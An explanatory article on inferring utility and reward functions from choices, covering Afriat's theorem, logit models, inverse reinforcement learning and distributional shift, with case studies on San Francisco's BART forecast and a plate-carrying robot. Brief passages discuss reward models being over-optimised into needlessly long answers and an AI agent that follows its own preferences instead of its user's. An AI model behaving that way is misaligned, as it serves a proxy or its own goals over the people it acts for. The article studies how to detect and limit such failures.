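# Inferring a User's Utility Function from Choices, and How Distributional Shift Can Make It Harmful

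## How a utility function is inferred from choices, and what can change afterwards

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so since the 1930s economists have recorded what people choose and searched for a function under which those choices make sense. Builders of AI systems now do the same, often so that the system can act for the people whose choices it observed.

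Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Barnes and colleagues fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists often want the utility function to answer questions that past data cannot settle. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has hardly varied the rate, so past data don't directly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then simulated lower ones. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on fuel, would leave most citizens better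 off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

In both examples, someone fits a function in one set of situations and uses it in another. This is much of the reason to infer preferences at all, since a record of past behaviour would usually be enough if nothing ever changed. Distributional shift is the difference between the situations in which people made the observed choices and those in which a system uses the inferred function, or learned utility. Under such a shift, the learned utility can diverge from the user's true utility, and a system that maximises the learned utility can then produce an outcome the user would hate.

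### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. X and Y come from a set of alternatives that are normally mutually exclusive. For someone making a decision, that set is the choice set, the options open to them at the time. The choice set matters as much as the choice when inferring a preference. If a diner picks curry from a menu of curry and cold porridge, an observer learns very little about how much the diner likes curry.

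Numbers can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two alternatives, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. A classic example of intransitive preferences is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with her original stamp and thirty cents less. No set of numbers can represent her preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Completeness is the more doubtful assumption in daily life. A person who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four, and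 her choice reveals no ranking of them. This makes it hard for someone else to choose for her when her favourite is unavailable.

Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe a diner who prefers curry to soup and soup to salad, and 100, 2 and 1 describe the same diner equally well. In cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, as they do on a thermometer, where the difference between 27°C and 29°C is the same as between 41°C and 43°C. The usual way to measure the gaps is with lotteries, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. If the diner is indifferent between soup for certain and a coin toss between curry and salad, then the utility of soup is exactly halfway between the other two. Ordinal utility is enough for an assistant that only chooses among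 outcomes that are certain, but an assistant needs cardinal utility to weigh a small chance of something terrible against a likely small gain.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preferences in terms of choice, without mentioning mental states. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked.

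According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and he may later have changed his mind. If a preference simply is a pattern of choice, a function that reproduces the pattern cannot be wrong about the person. But the function can be wrong if a preference is an evaluation in the person's mind, because choices are then only evidence of it, and sometimes poor evidence. Talk of a "true utility" makes sense only on this second view.

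On either view, we must first ask which records of choice a utility function could explain. Sydney Afriat answered this for shopping in 1967, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a short proof of his theorem. The data are a finite list of purchases, each with the prices at the time. A shopper who buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more reveals a preference for x over y, and a strict preference if y would have cost less. Afriat's theorem states that a utility function that rises with the quantity of every good can explain the list if and only if the list contains no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict.

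A shopper buys four apples and one pear in a week when apples cost £2 and pears £1. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys one apple and four pears. Each basket cost £9, and in each week the other basket would have cost £6. The shopper has therefore revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other, and no utility function can represent both preferences.

When there are no cycles, the proof builds a function that does fit. For each purchase t one looks for a number u_t, the utility of what the shopper bought, and a positive number λ_t, the worth of an extra pound to the shopper at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

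u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

A computer can solve these inequalities by linear programming. Each purchase then defines a sloping plane, and a basket's utility is the height of the lowest plane at that basket, so the function also assigns a utility to baskets nobody has ever bought.

Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the condition that more is better, a function that gives every basket the same number would explain any record of choices. Even with the condition, the theorem guarantees that a function exists but doesn't identify which of many is the right one. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies Afriat's test to a radar's responses to work out whether it is maximising something and, if so, what. He estimates a set of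 utility functions and considers a single best estimate useless, because any increasing transformation of a function that fits will fit too.

### Noisy choices and the logit model

Real people choose less consistently than Afriat's shopper. They order curry on Monday and soup on Tuesday from the same menu at the same prices. They also can't taste a single grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. If each cup in a long row has one more grain than the last, a person will find every neighbouring pair equally good and still prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Choices between nearly equal options will look random to an observer.

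To learn from such choices one needs a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's utility to the choices they make, errors included. The most common is the logit, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b in the choice set. The economist Daniel McFadden obtained it in the 1970s from a simple picture. Each option is worth u(a) plus a random extra that the chooser knows and the observer does not, such as a craving or a bad memory of the place. The chooser always takes the best total. If the extras are independent and follow one particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, then the chance that option a comes out on top is exactly the formula above. Some machine-learning work uses the same formula and treats the randomness as the chooser's mistakes.

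Taking logarithms turns the formula into a measuring instrument:

log(P(a)/P(b)) = u(a) − u(b).

Two options that a person picks equally often have equal utility. If the person picks one option 73% of the time, its utility is one unit higher than the alternative's, and 88% means two units. The noise in a person's choices therefore lets us infer the size of the gap between utilities, which we couldn't do if the person chose with perfect consistency. We can infer only the gaps, because adding 100 to every utility changes no prediction. The formula also makes wrong predictions when a duplicate of an existing option is added to the choice set, a problem discussed in the San Francisco rail case.

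Consider an assistant that orders a user's lunch. Its designer assumes that the user cares about the wait in minutes and the price in pounds, with unknown weights a and b:

u = −a × minutes − b × price.

The user's usual meal takes 10 minutes and costs £8. When the alternative takes 30 minutes and costs £5, the user picks the usual meal 73% of the time. When the alternative takes 20 minutes and costs £4, the user picks the usual meal half the time. The logit turns these two figures into utility gaps of 1 and 0:

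20a − 3b = 1
10a − 4b = 0

The solution is a = 0.08 and b = 0.2, so a minute's wait is as bad for this user as paying 40p more. The usual meal scores −0.8 − 1.6 = −2.4.

Percentages as firm as these need a long record. With a short one, the assistant does better to keep several candidate functions in play and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(u | choices) ∝ P(u) × P(choices | u).

The prior, P(u), is how plausible the designer considered each candidate before seeing any choices. The choice model supplies the other factor. Suppose the only rival candidate is a more patient user with a = 0.02 and the same b, and the two are equally likely under the prior. The patient user would choose the usual meal over the 30-minute one 45% of the time. If the user faces that pair ten times and chooses the usual meal seven times, the odds become about 3.5 to 1 in favour of the impatient candidate, a probability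 of 78%.

### Decisions in sequence

A user's lunch choices can depend on each other. A user with a weekly budget may choose the £4 meal on Monday to afford something better on Friday, and a model fitted only to Monday choices would represent that as a preference for cheap food.

The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (say, the day of the week and the money left) and a set of actions (the meals on offer). A transition rule, p(s'|s,a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. A reward function, r(s,a), gives a number at each step, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is a utility function for decisions made in sequence, and the person wants to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.

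Someone choosing in an MDP compares more than immediate rewards. The relevant quantity for each action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where V(s') is the value of arriving in s' and carrying on from there. Monday's cheap meal can have a low r and a high Q. Putting Q in place of u in the logit formula gives a choice model for whole sequences of actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed states and actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that maximises a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. It is appealing partly because designers often cannot write down the reward function themselves, even for a task as familiar as scrambling an egg well.

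A widely used version, by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes and price. The algorithm starts by guessing the weights and solves the MDP for the policy they imply. It then compares the expected total of each feature under that policy with the total in the observed behaviour. It raises the weight on any feature the policy collects too little of, lowers the weight on any it collects too much of, and repeats until the totals match. Ziebart's group tested the approach on Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. Rawat and Rust show that the method is mathematically almost the same as the logit models of sequential choice that economists had been estimating since the 1980s.

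IRL has weaknesses that later cases examine. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) also found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a very mild error in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The lunch assistant can go wrong even when neither problem is present.

### A meal with nuts in it

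Every meal on the assistant's record was free of nuts. Perhaps the user chose a nut-free canteen for that reason long before the record began, and has only ever ordered from it. If we add a third term to the utility, a penalty c for any meal that contains nuts, the value of c doesn't affect the probability the model gives to any recorded choice. Ziebart's procedure can't determine c either. Neither the observed meals nor those available to the fitted policy contain nuts, so the totals match at zero and the procedure never moves c from its starting value.

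In practice that value is likely to be zero, or the designer has left nuts out of the model, which has the same effect. The learned utility function then fits the recorded choices as well as it would with any other value of c. It also passes a test on held-back choices, because those were nut-free too. Economists would call this a failure of identifiability, because even unlimited data on nut-free lunches would not determine c, and so would not single out one utility function.

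Then a new restaurant opens and offers a meal that takes 5 minutes, costs £5 and contains nuts, which the user is allergic to. The new meal scores −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4, against −2.4 for the usual meal, so the assistant orders it.

Bayes' rule would not have helped on its own, because the recorded choices are equally likely under every value of c and so leave its probabilities unchanged. Any protection has to come from the prior, so the designer would have had to think of nuts in advance. Suppose the designer had allowed a 2% chance that the user has an allergy, with c = 50. The new meal's expected utility would then be −1.4 − 0.02 × 50 = −2.4, equal to that of the usual meal. At any higher chance, the assistant would not have chosen the new meal.

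### What can change

The nut meal was a new option with a feature absent from the record. New outcomes and options are the most obvious form of distributional shift. A planner forecasting traffic on an unbuilt railway faces the same difficulty, as does a robot that encounters a kind of terrain it wasn't trained on.

Sometimes an option's consequences change while its name stays the same. For example, the usual curry may now come from a kitchen that fries it in peanut oil, or the courier may take 40 minutes instead of 10. In an MDP, this means the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) have changed and the reward function r has not. An assistant that has learned which outcomes the user wants can adapt if it knows about the new kitchen, but one that has learned only to value the action "order the curry" will keep ordering it. Both assistants would have matched the user's past behaviour equally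 well.

The user's preferences can change too. If someone gets a pay rise and stops minding about price, or develops an allergy, their past choices no longer reflect their current preferences. Such a preference shift may happen naturally, or the system may cause it. For example, a user whose assistant orders salty food every day for a year may acquire a taste for salt. It is then unclear whether the assistant should serve the earlier utility function or the later one, and collecting more choices does not answer this question.

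Finally, a system can produce a shift by its own optimisation, even if nothing else in the world changes. The user used to choose from two or three meals, but the assistant might search every item that every shop in the city will deliver. Under the learned utility, a 50p sachet of ketchup that arrives in one minute scores −0.18, far above any lunch. The sachet had always been for sale, but the menus the user saw contained only meals, so the fit gave no weight to whether an item was a meal, and a search for the highest score will pick items like the sachet.

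Developers of chat assistants face the same problem. They fit a reward model, which is a learned utility function for answers, to people's comparisons between answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as a distributional shift, because the reward model is fitted to answers from the initial language model but has to score answers from one that differs from it more and more as training continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example. If longer answers tended to win the comparisons, training can produce needlessly long answers that score well but serve the user worse.

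### Regret

Regret measures the harm: it is how much true utility is lost by acting on the learned utility instead of the true one. For a single decision,

regret = u(best option in the choice set) − u(option with the highest learned utility),

where u is the true utility in both terms. For decisions in sequence, it is the difference in expected total true reward between the policy that is best for the true reward function and the policy that is best for the learned one. If the allergic user's c is 50, the nut meal has a true utility of −51.4 and the usual meal −2.4, so the regret is 49. For any c above 1 it is c − 1.

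This is why accurate prediction of past choices does not bound regret. None of the recorded lunches involved nuts, so the assistant predicts them equally well whether the true c is 2 or 2,000, but the regret is 1 in the first case and 1,999 in the second. An assistant can also predict poorly and have no regret. If the learned utility were ten times the true one, the assistant would expect the user to choose the usual meal over the 30-minute one practically every time, when the user actually does so 73% of the time. It would still rank every meal correctly, so it would order the right one.

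Outcomes that are rare in the data can do as much damage as absent ones. Developers commonly train a language model to score highly on a reward model while penalising it for straying from its starting behaviour. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this amounts to multiplying the starting probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of an odd type that the reward model wrongly scores seven units above the rest, and the penalty has a strength of 1. Since exp(7) is about 1,100, the odd type ends up as roughly half of the trained model's answers. Testing the reward model on the original answers would hardly have revealed the error, because it affected only one answer in a thousand. The paper therefore judges a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy obtains, rather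 than by prediction error.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) surveys work on real reward models and similarly reports that high accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data does not guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. Combining several reward models helps but does not remove every blind spot.

If the learned and true utilities never differ by more than ε on any option in the choice set, the regret from acting on the learned one is at most 2ε, because it can underrate the best option by up to ε and overrate the one it picks by up to ε. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a bound of this type for sequences of decisions, in which regret falls to zero as the distance between the two reward functions does. But computing that distance requires the true reward function, which designers have only in experiments where they wrote it themselves.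 For a real user, they have a list of choices from whatever choice sets happened to come up.

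## Rail travel in San Francisco: a forecast for an option nobody had yet chosen

In the early 1970s, commuters around San Francisco could drive to work, share a car or take a bus. The Bay Area Rapid Transit railway, or BART, was still under construction, so nobody had yet chosen or rejected it. Daniel McFadden, who had recently derived the logit model from utility maximisation, used data on commuters' existing trips to forecast how many would take the train. When BART opened, his team could compare the forecast with what people did.

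Most planners at the time used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them, like the pull between two planets (McFadden, 2002, *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*). These models are useful for tracking flows on an existing network, but it is very hard to use them to forecast how many people will ride a new railway. In 1971 McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers instead, and tried the idea on trips in Pittsburgh. His team then surveyed Bay Area commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

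### From journeys to attributes

Knowing how much a commuter likes the bus doesn't help much in predicting how much they would value a train. McFadden's team therefore described each way of getting to work by its attributes, such as cost, minutes on board and minutes on foot, and estimated a weight for each attribute, much as the lunch assistant did with waits and prices. With those weights, they could estimate the utility of any new option whose attributes were known.

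In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Kenneth Train (1977) describes one of the project's models, which he fitted to 771 workers surveyed before BART was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. An extra minute on the bus lowered utility by 0.026, and an extra minute of walking lowered it by 0.069. The model measures cost relative to the commuter's wage, and on that scale a minute of walking was as bad as losing 2.4 minutes' pay, and a minute on the bus as bad as losing 0.9 minutes' pay.

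Suppose BART would save a commuter 20 minutes a day on board compared with the bus but add 10 minutes of walking, with everything else equal. The time saved raises BART's utility by 20 × 0.0259 = 0.52 and the extra walking lowers it by 10 × 0.0689 = 0.69, so BART's utility is 0.17 lower than the bus's. Under the logit formula, the commuter is then exp(−0.17) = 0.84 times as likely to take BART as the bus, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to have ridden BART.

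The forecast assumes that commuters mind a minute on BART as much as a minute on a bus, and that the list of attributes covers everything about BART that matters to them. No list is complete, so the model includes a constant for each way of travelling, which captures the average effect of unmeasured attributes such as comfort or fear of crime. BART had no passengers yet, so Train could not estimate its constants and used those for the bus instead. Driving to a BART station got the constant for driving to a bus stop, and likewise for walking.

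### A forecast that was nearly right

McFadden reports these shares of journeys to work:

| | Predicted | Actual (1975) | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |

The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden says it was based loosely on gravity models, with some boosterism added. His own figure for BART was almost exactly right, but he writes that to some extent the team was "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport, and the second error led them to underrate the importance of reaching BART by car or bus.

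The first of these errors was large. Train took the weights estimated before BART, applied them to commuters surveyed after it opened, and split BART's riders by how they got to the station. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did. It predicted that 0.8% would take a bus to it, close to the actual 0.9%, and that 3.9% would drive to it, below the actual 5.2%. Its total for BART was 12.3%, which is closer to the official forecast than to the actual 6.8%.

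Train then removed walking to BART from everyone's options, dropped the four people who had walked, and recalculated the other shares. The results match McFadden's table to the decimal. The well-known 6.3% therefore appears to be a forecast for commuters who don't walk to the station, calculated after the model had failed on those who do. It is still good evidence that the weights carried over to a new railway for people who reached it by car or bus, though only 39 of the roughly 630 commuters in the sample did so.

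A forecast can have the right number of passengers and still be wrong about how they reach the station, because an overestimate of walkers can offset an underestimate of drivers. In Train's first forecast, six in ten BART riders would walk to the station. Fewer than one in ten actually did, and more than three-quarters drove. A planner who relied on that forecast would have built far too little parking.

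To find out why the model had predicted poorly for walkers, Train refitted it to choices made after BART opened. He suspected that people disliked a minute's walk to a station more than a minute's walk to a bus stop, because car parks surrounded many stations, but he found no significant difference. However, the constant for walking to BART was well below the one for walking to a bus, so something the team had not measured was putting people off that option. The team could not have learned this from choices made before BART, just as nobody could learn of a person's nut allergy from their choices among nut-free lunches.

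Train thought the forecast of bus passengers was too high because the walking times were too short. The project had taken its 1975 walking times from a simulation of the network planned for 1980. It removed the bus lines that did not exist yet, but did not lengthen the walking times to match. Train called both explanations tentative.

McFadden recommends asking people what they would choose in carefully constructed hypothetical situations, a safeguard that economists have developed since then. These stated preferences can show how people perceive a new product before anyone can buy it, although they depend on a good description of the product.

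### The red bus and the blue bus

Train also considered whether the logit itself was at fault. Under the logit, the odds of choosing option a over option b are exp(u(a) − u(b)), and no third option can change them. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), was very convenient for the BART forecast because Train could estimate weights from four ways of travelling, add three more, and later remove one.

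The property fails when a new option closely resembles an old one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) credits the economist Gérard Debreu with pointing this out first, in 1960. In the standard example, which Bierlaire works through in *Nested logit models*, commuters can take a car or a red bus, with equal travel times. The logit gives each option 50%. When a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour becomes available, all three options have the same utility, so the logit gives each a third. This implies that one driver in three would switch to the bus just because it now comes in two colours. More plausibly, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two colours, for shares of 50%, 25% and 25%.

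The mistake comes from the random term that the logit adds to each option's utility. Two identical buses should have the same term, since someone who dislikes the red bus for its hard seats would dislike the blue one for the same reason. But the logit draws each term independently, so adding a second bus gives buses another chance to have a higher utility than the car.

IIA can distort the learned utility as well as the forecast. Suppose a canteen offers soup and five nearly identical curries, and a diner who likes soup and curry equally picks soup half the time and each curry a tenth of the time. An assistant that fits a logit to these choices will estimate that soup is worth log(5) = 1.6 units more than each curry. If the canteen then cuts the menu to soup and one curry, the assistant will predict that the diner chooses soup 83% of the time, but the diner would actually choose it 50% of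 the time.

Jerry Hausman and McFadden devised a test for the problem in 1984. The test compares the model's estimates from the full choice set with its estimates from a subset of the options. If IIA holds, the two should not differ systematically.

### Nested and mixed logit

The nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s, puts similar options in a group, or nest. One can picture the commuter deciding between car and bus first, and then between red and blue. The bus nest as a whole has the utility

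u(bus) = λ log(exp(u(red)/λ) + exp(u(blue)/λ)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the more alike the buses are. If the car and both buses have equal utility, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit's answer of a third. At λ = 0.5 the share is 41%, and it approaches 50% as λ approaches 0.

The mixed logit drops the assumption that one set of weights fits everybody. It divides the population into groups, each of which follows a logit with its own weights, and adds up their choices. Suppose half of commuters value the car four units above any bus and the other half value any bus four units above the car. With one bus on offer, the car gets 50%. With two, its share falls only to 48.7%, because hardly anyone was close to switching. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof by McFadden and Train that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved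 model of random utility as closely as one likes. Fitting a mixed logit usually requires simulation, which takes more computation.

Both models still require judgement about a new option. When the only bus is red, the nest's utility is u(red) whatever λ is, so choices between a car and a red bus cannot determine λ. The modeller therefore has to decide, before the blue bus arrives, which existing options it resembles. This is easy for buses but would have been harder for BART, which shared some attributes with a bus and had others that no bus did.

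IIA was a minor cause of the BART errors. Train fitted two models in which commuters first chose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then picked a type of public transport. These models overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the ordinary logit. They had a better rule for substitution between options, but still lacked the information about walking to BART.

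### Predicting a choice and making it for someone

McFadden's team forecast commuters' travel choices and could check the forecast by later asking commuters what they had chosen. When a system maximises a learned utility on someone's behalf, that utility must track what is good for the person. The person's later choices are a much weaker check on this than on a forecast of behaviour.

McFadden notes that people are more sensitive to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking, than to indirect costs, such as wear on the car. Suppose a commuter's drive costs $6 a day in petrol and parking and another $5 in wear, which she ignores. BART would cost her $8 and is equally convenient. She compares $6 with $8 and drives. A model that leaves out wear predicts her choices correctly, so a forecaster should leave it out. An assistant that used the same model to plan her commute would keep her driving. If she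 would care about the wear once she noticed it, she would be losing $3 a day, yet each day she drove would seem to confirm that the assistant was right.

McFadden argues that such lapses need not ruin a forecast. People learn protective habits, like adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting their eyes, which keep them from straying too far from their own interests. So models of self-interested choice are often roughly right even though nobody consciously maximises anything. But he also says that perceptions are especially changeable when the alternatives are unfamiliar, and people have had no chance to learn habits for those.

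An error in a learned utility function can also do more harm when an assistant acts on it than when a planner uses it to forecast. Overrating the walk to BART made the forecast for that option wrong by seven percentage points. An assistant with the same learned utility would have sent commuters to the station on foot whenever that option scored highest, even though hardly anyone in 1975 wanted to travel that way. Similarly, a planner can forecast ridership from the tastes of typical commuters, but an assistant that gives everyone the typical commuter's favourite will fail anyone with different tastes.

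Economists have recently applied these models to AI agents. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) considers an agent that chooses for a user and asks whether its choices reflect the user's preferences or its own. In the model, the agent follows the user's logit with probability α and otherwise follows a logit based on its own utility function. If the two utility functions differ and α is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent's choices must violate IIA somewhere, and the violation can be used to work out α.

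In one example, the user picks three options 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the time, and the agent picks each a third of the time. With the third option removed, the agent picks the first 7 times in 15 and the second 8 times in 15. Its odds of picking the first over the second fall from 1 to 7/8, whereas a single logit model would keep them fixed. Solving the equations shows that the agent follows the user half the time and that its own ranking is the reverse of the user's. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices can generally recover both utility functions if there are four or more options, but can't tell which one is the user's.

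The paper is purely theoretical, and its method could mislead in a case like the red and blue buses. Its model is a mixed logit with two groups, so it can closely fit the choices of a fully obedient agent whose user regards the two buses as the same. An analyst who lacks the user's own choices might then credit the agent with a second set of preferences that it does not have. The method also measures alignment against the user's choices, so an agent that copied the commuter's neglect of wear on her car would count as perfectly aligned.

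## A robot in a changed environment: many reward functions fit the same behaviour

McFadden's team had to forecast how commuters would respond to a railway that did not exist yet. A household robot can face a similar problem when someone knocks a hole in a wall.

The robot watches a person carry plates from the dining table to the kitchen so that it can take over the job. One step forward from the table leads to a doorway, the only way into the kitchen, and another leads into the kitchen, where the trip ends. The robot uses IRL to look for a reward function that explains the trip. One candidate gives 1 point for reaching the kitchen. Another gives 0.9 points for stepping into the doorway and nothing for the kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point earned on the second step is worth 0.9 at the start, so the trip has the same value under both.

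The owner then builds a second door beside the table that opens straight into the kitchen. Under the kitchen reward, the new door is worth 1 and the old route 0.9, so the robot uses the new door. Under the doorway reward, the old route is still worth 0.9 and the new door is worth nothing, so the robot keeps walking the long way round, which is only a nuisance. But if the owner later turns the space behind the old doorway into a bathroom, the same robot will carry dirty plates into it. Observing more trips in the old house would not have prevented this, because both rewards produce the same behaviour there.

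### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Ng and Russell acknowledged in their 2000 paper on IRL that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Similarly, a utility function that gives every basket the same number explains any record of shopping. A reward function that depends only on the state fits the person's behaviour if and only if their action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Usually a great many functions meet this condition.

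The zero reward drops out if the robot assumes that people choose noisily, as in the logit model, because it then predicts that the person wanders about at random. Other candidates survive. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates all of them for a person who follows a version of the logit for sequences of decisions. If π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and λ is how noisy the choices are, then the rewards that fit are

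r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s'),

where v(s) can be any number at all for each state. In a house with 100 distinguishable positions, the robot could know the person's behaviour perfectly and still have 100 numbers to fill in as it liked.

### Potential shaping

The freedom in v has a simple interpretation. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied a way of altering a reward function that they called potential shaping:

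r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + βΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Entering a state with a high potential adds a bonus to the reward, and leaving it subtracts slightly more, to make up for the discount. Over a whole trajectory, the bonus for entering each state cancels the discounted penalty for leaving it, until only −Φ(starting state) is left. Every policy loses that same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

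The doorway reward is the kitchen reward after shaping, with a potential of 1 for the doorway and 0 for everywhere else:

| Move in the old house | Kitchen reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Doorway to kitchen | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Doorway back to table | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The last row prevents the robot from earning points by pacing in and out of the doorway, since 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

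Shaping would also be harmless in the new house if the robot applied the formula to every step. Going from the table straight into the kitchen would earn 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the robot would take the new door. But nobody could take that step in the old house, so the person's behaviour did not determine its reward, and the robot set it to zero.

A robot can also go wrong when every state and action is familiar. Many IRL methods store the reward as a function of the state and action alone, r(s,a), not the resulting state. In the old house, stepping forward from the table always led to the doorway and stepping left led to a cupboard, so the robot stores 0.9 for forward and 0 for left. Suppose the owner then swaps the doorway and the cupboard. The shaping formula would give 0 for stepping into the cupboard, but the robot still uses its stored 0.9 for "forward from the table". It steps forward into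 the cupboard, returns to the table for a reward of 0, and repeats, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.7. Taking the plates to the kitchen would earn 0 under the stored reward. Under the true reward, the kitchen trip is worth 0.9 and the cupboard 0, so the regret is 0.9, the full value available.

The 0.9 was a reward given in advance for the value of being in the doorway. When the transition probabilities change, the robot keeps collecting this reward without ever reaching the doorway.

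### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

Not all of this freedom is harmful. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to compare two things: the set of reward functions that a source of data cannot tell apart, and the set that a given use can treat as interchangeable. If every pair of rewards that the data confuse also leads to the same result in use, the ambiguity costs nothing. They work out what remains undetermined with unlimited data of several kinds:

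| What the system observes | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
| Logit behaviour | Potential shaping, and how reward is split among the possible results of an action | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of behaviour | The reward for steps that are impossible in that environment | Yes |
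| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping, the scale of the rewards and steps out of reach | Not when outcomes are uncertain |

Skalse (2025) shows in the thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that logit behaviour provides enough information to rank all policies in the same environment. Optimal behaviour generally doesn't, which matters if the robot can't carry out the best policy and has to settle for another.

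Asking the person to compare pieces of behaviour removes the ambiguity from shaping altogether. The robot could ask the person to compare a walk that ends in the doorway with staying at the table. Under the doorway reward, the walk is 0.9 points better, so the person should choose it 71% of the time under the logit model. Someone who only wants to reach the kitchen has no reason to prefer either. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because the system infers the size of each difference in reward from how often the person picks each option. These comparisons also cannot determine the reward for stepping through a door that does not exist yet.

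Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can make different actions best once the robot uses them in another environment. Skalse gives an example on a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The first reward gives 1 point for each of those three moves. The second gives −1 for right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right. Trying to go right earns 1 point on average under either. If the moves to the left have the same numbers with the opposite sign, and moving straight up or down earns nothing, every action has the same average reward under both, so watching the agent on the slippery floor can never show which reward it has. On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly where it means to, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second.

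If the transition probabilities differ for some action in some state, there are rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment but are as far apart as possible in the new one, by a standard measure of distance that runs from 0 to 1. This holds however small the difference between the environments is. It is less serious in practice than it sounds, because the proof adds an arbitrarily large multiple of a reward that averages to zero in the old environment. A designer who knows that no single step can be worth a million points can rule out many of these functions. The result also requires a reward that depends on where a step lands. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be varied across landing places in this way, but the shaping that sent the robot into the cupboard is still possible.

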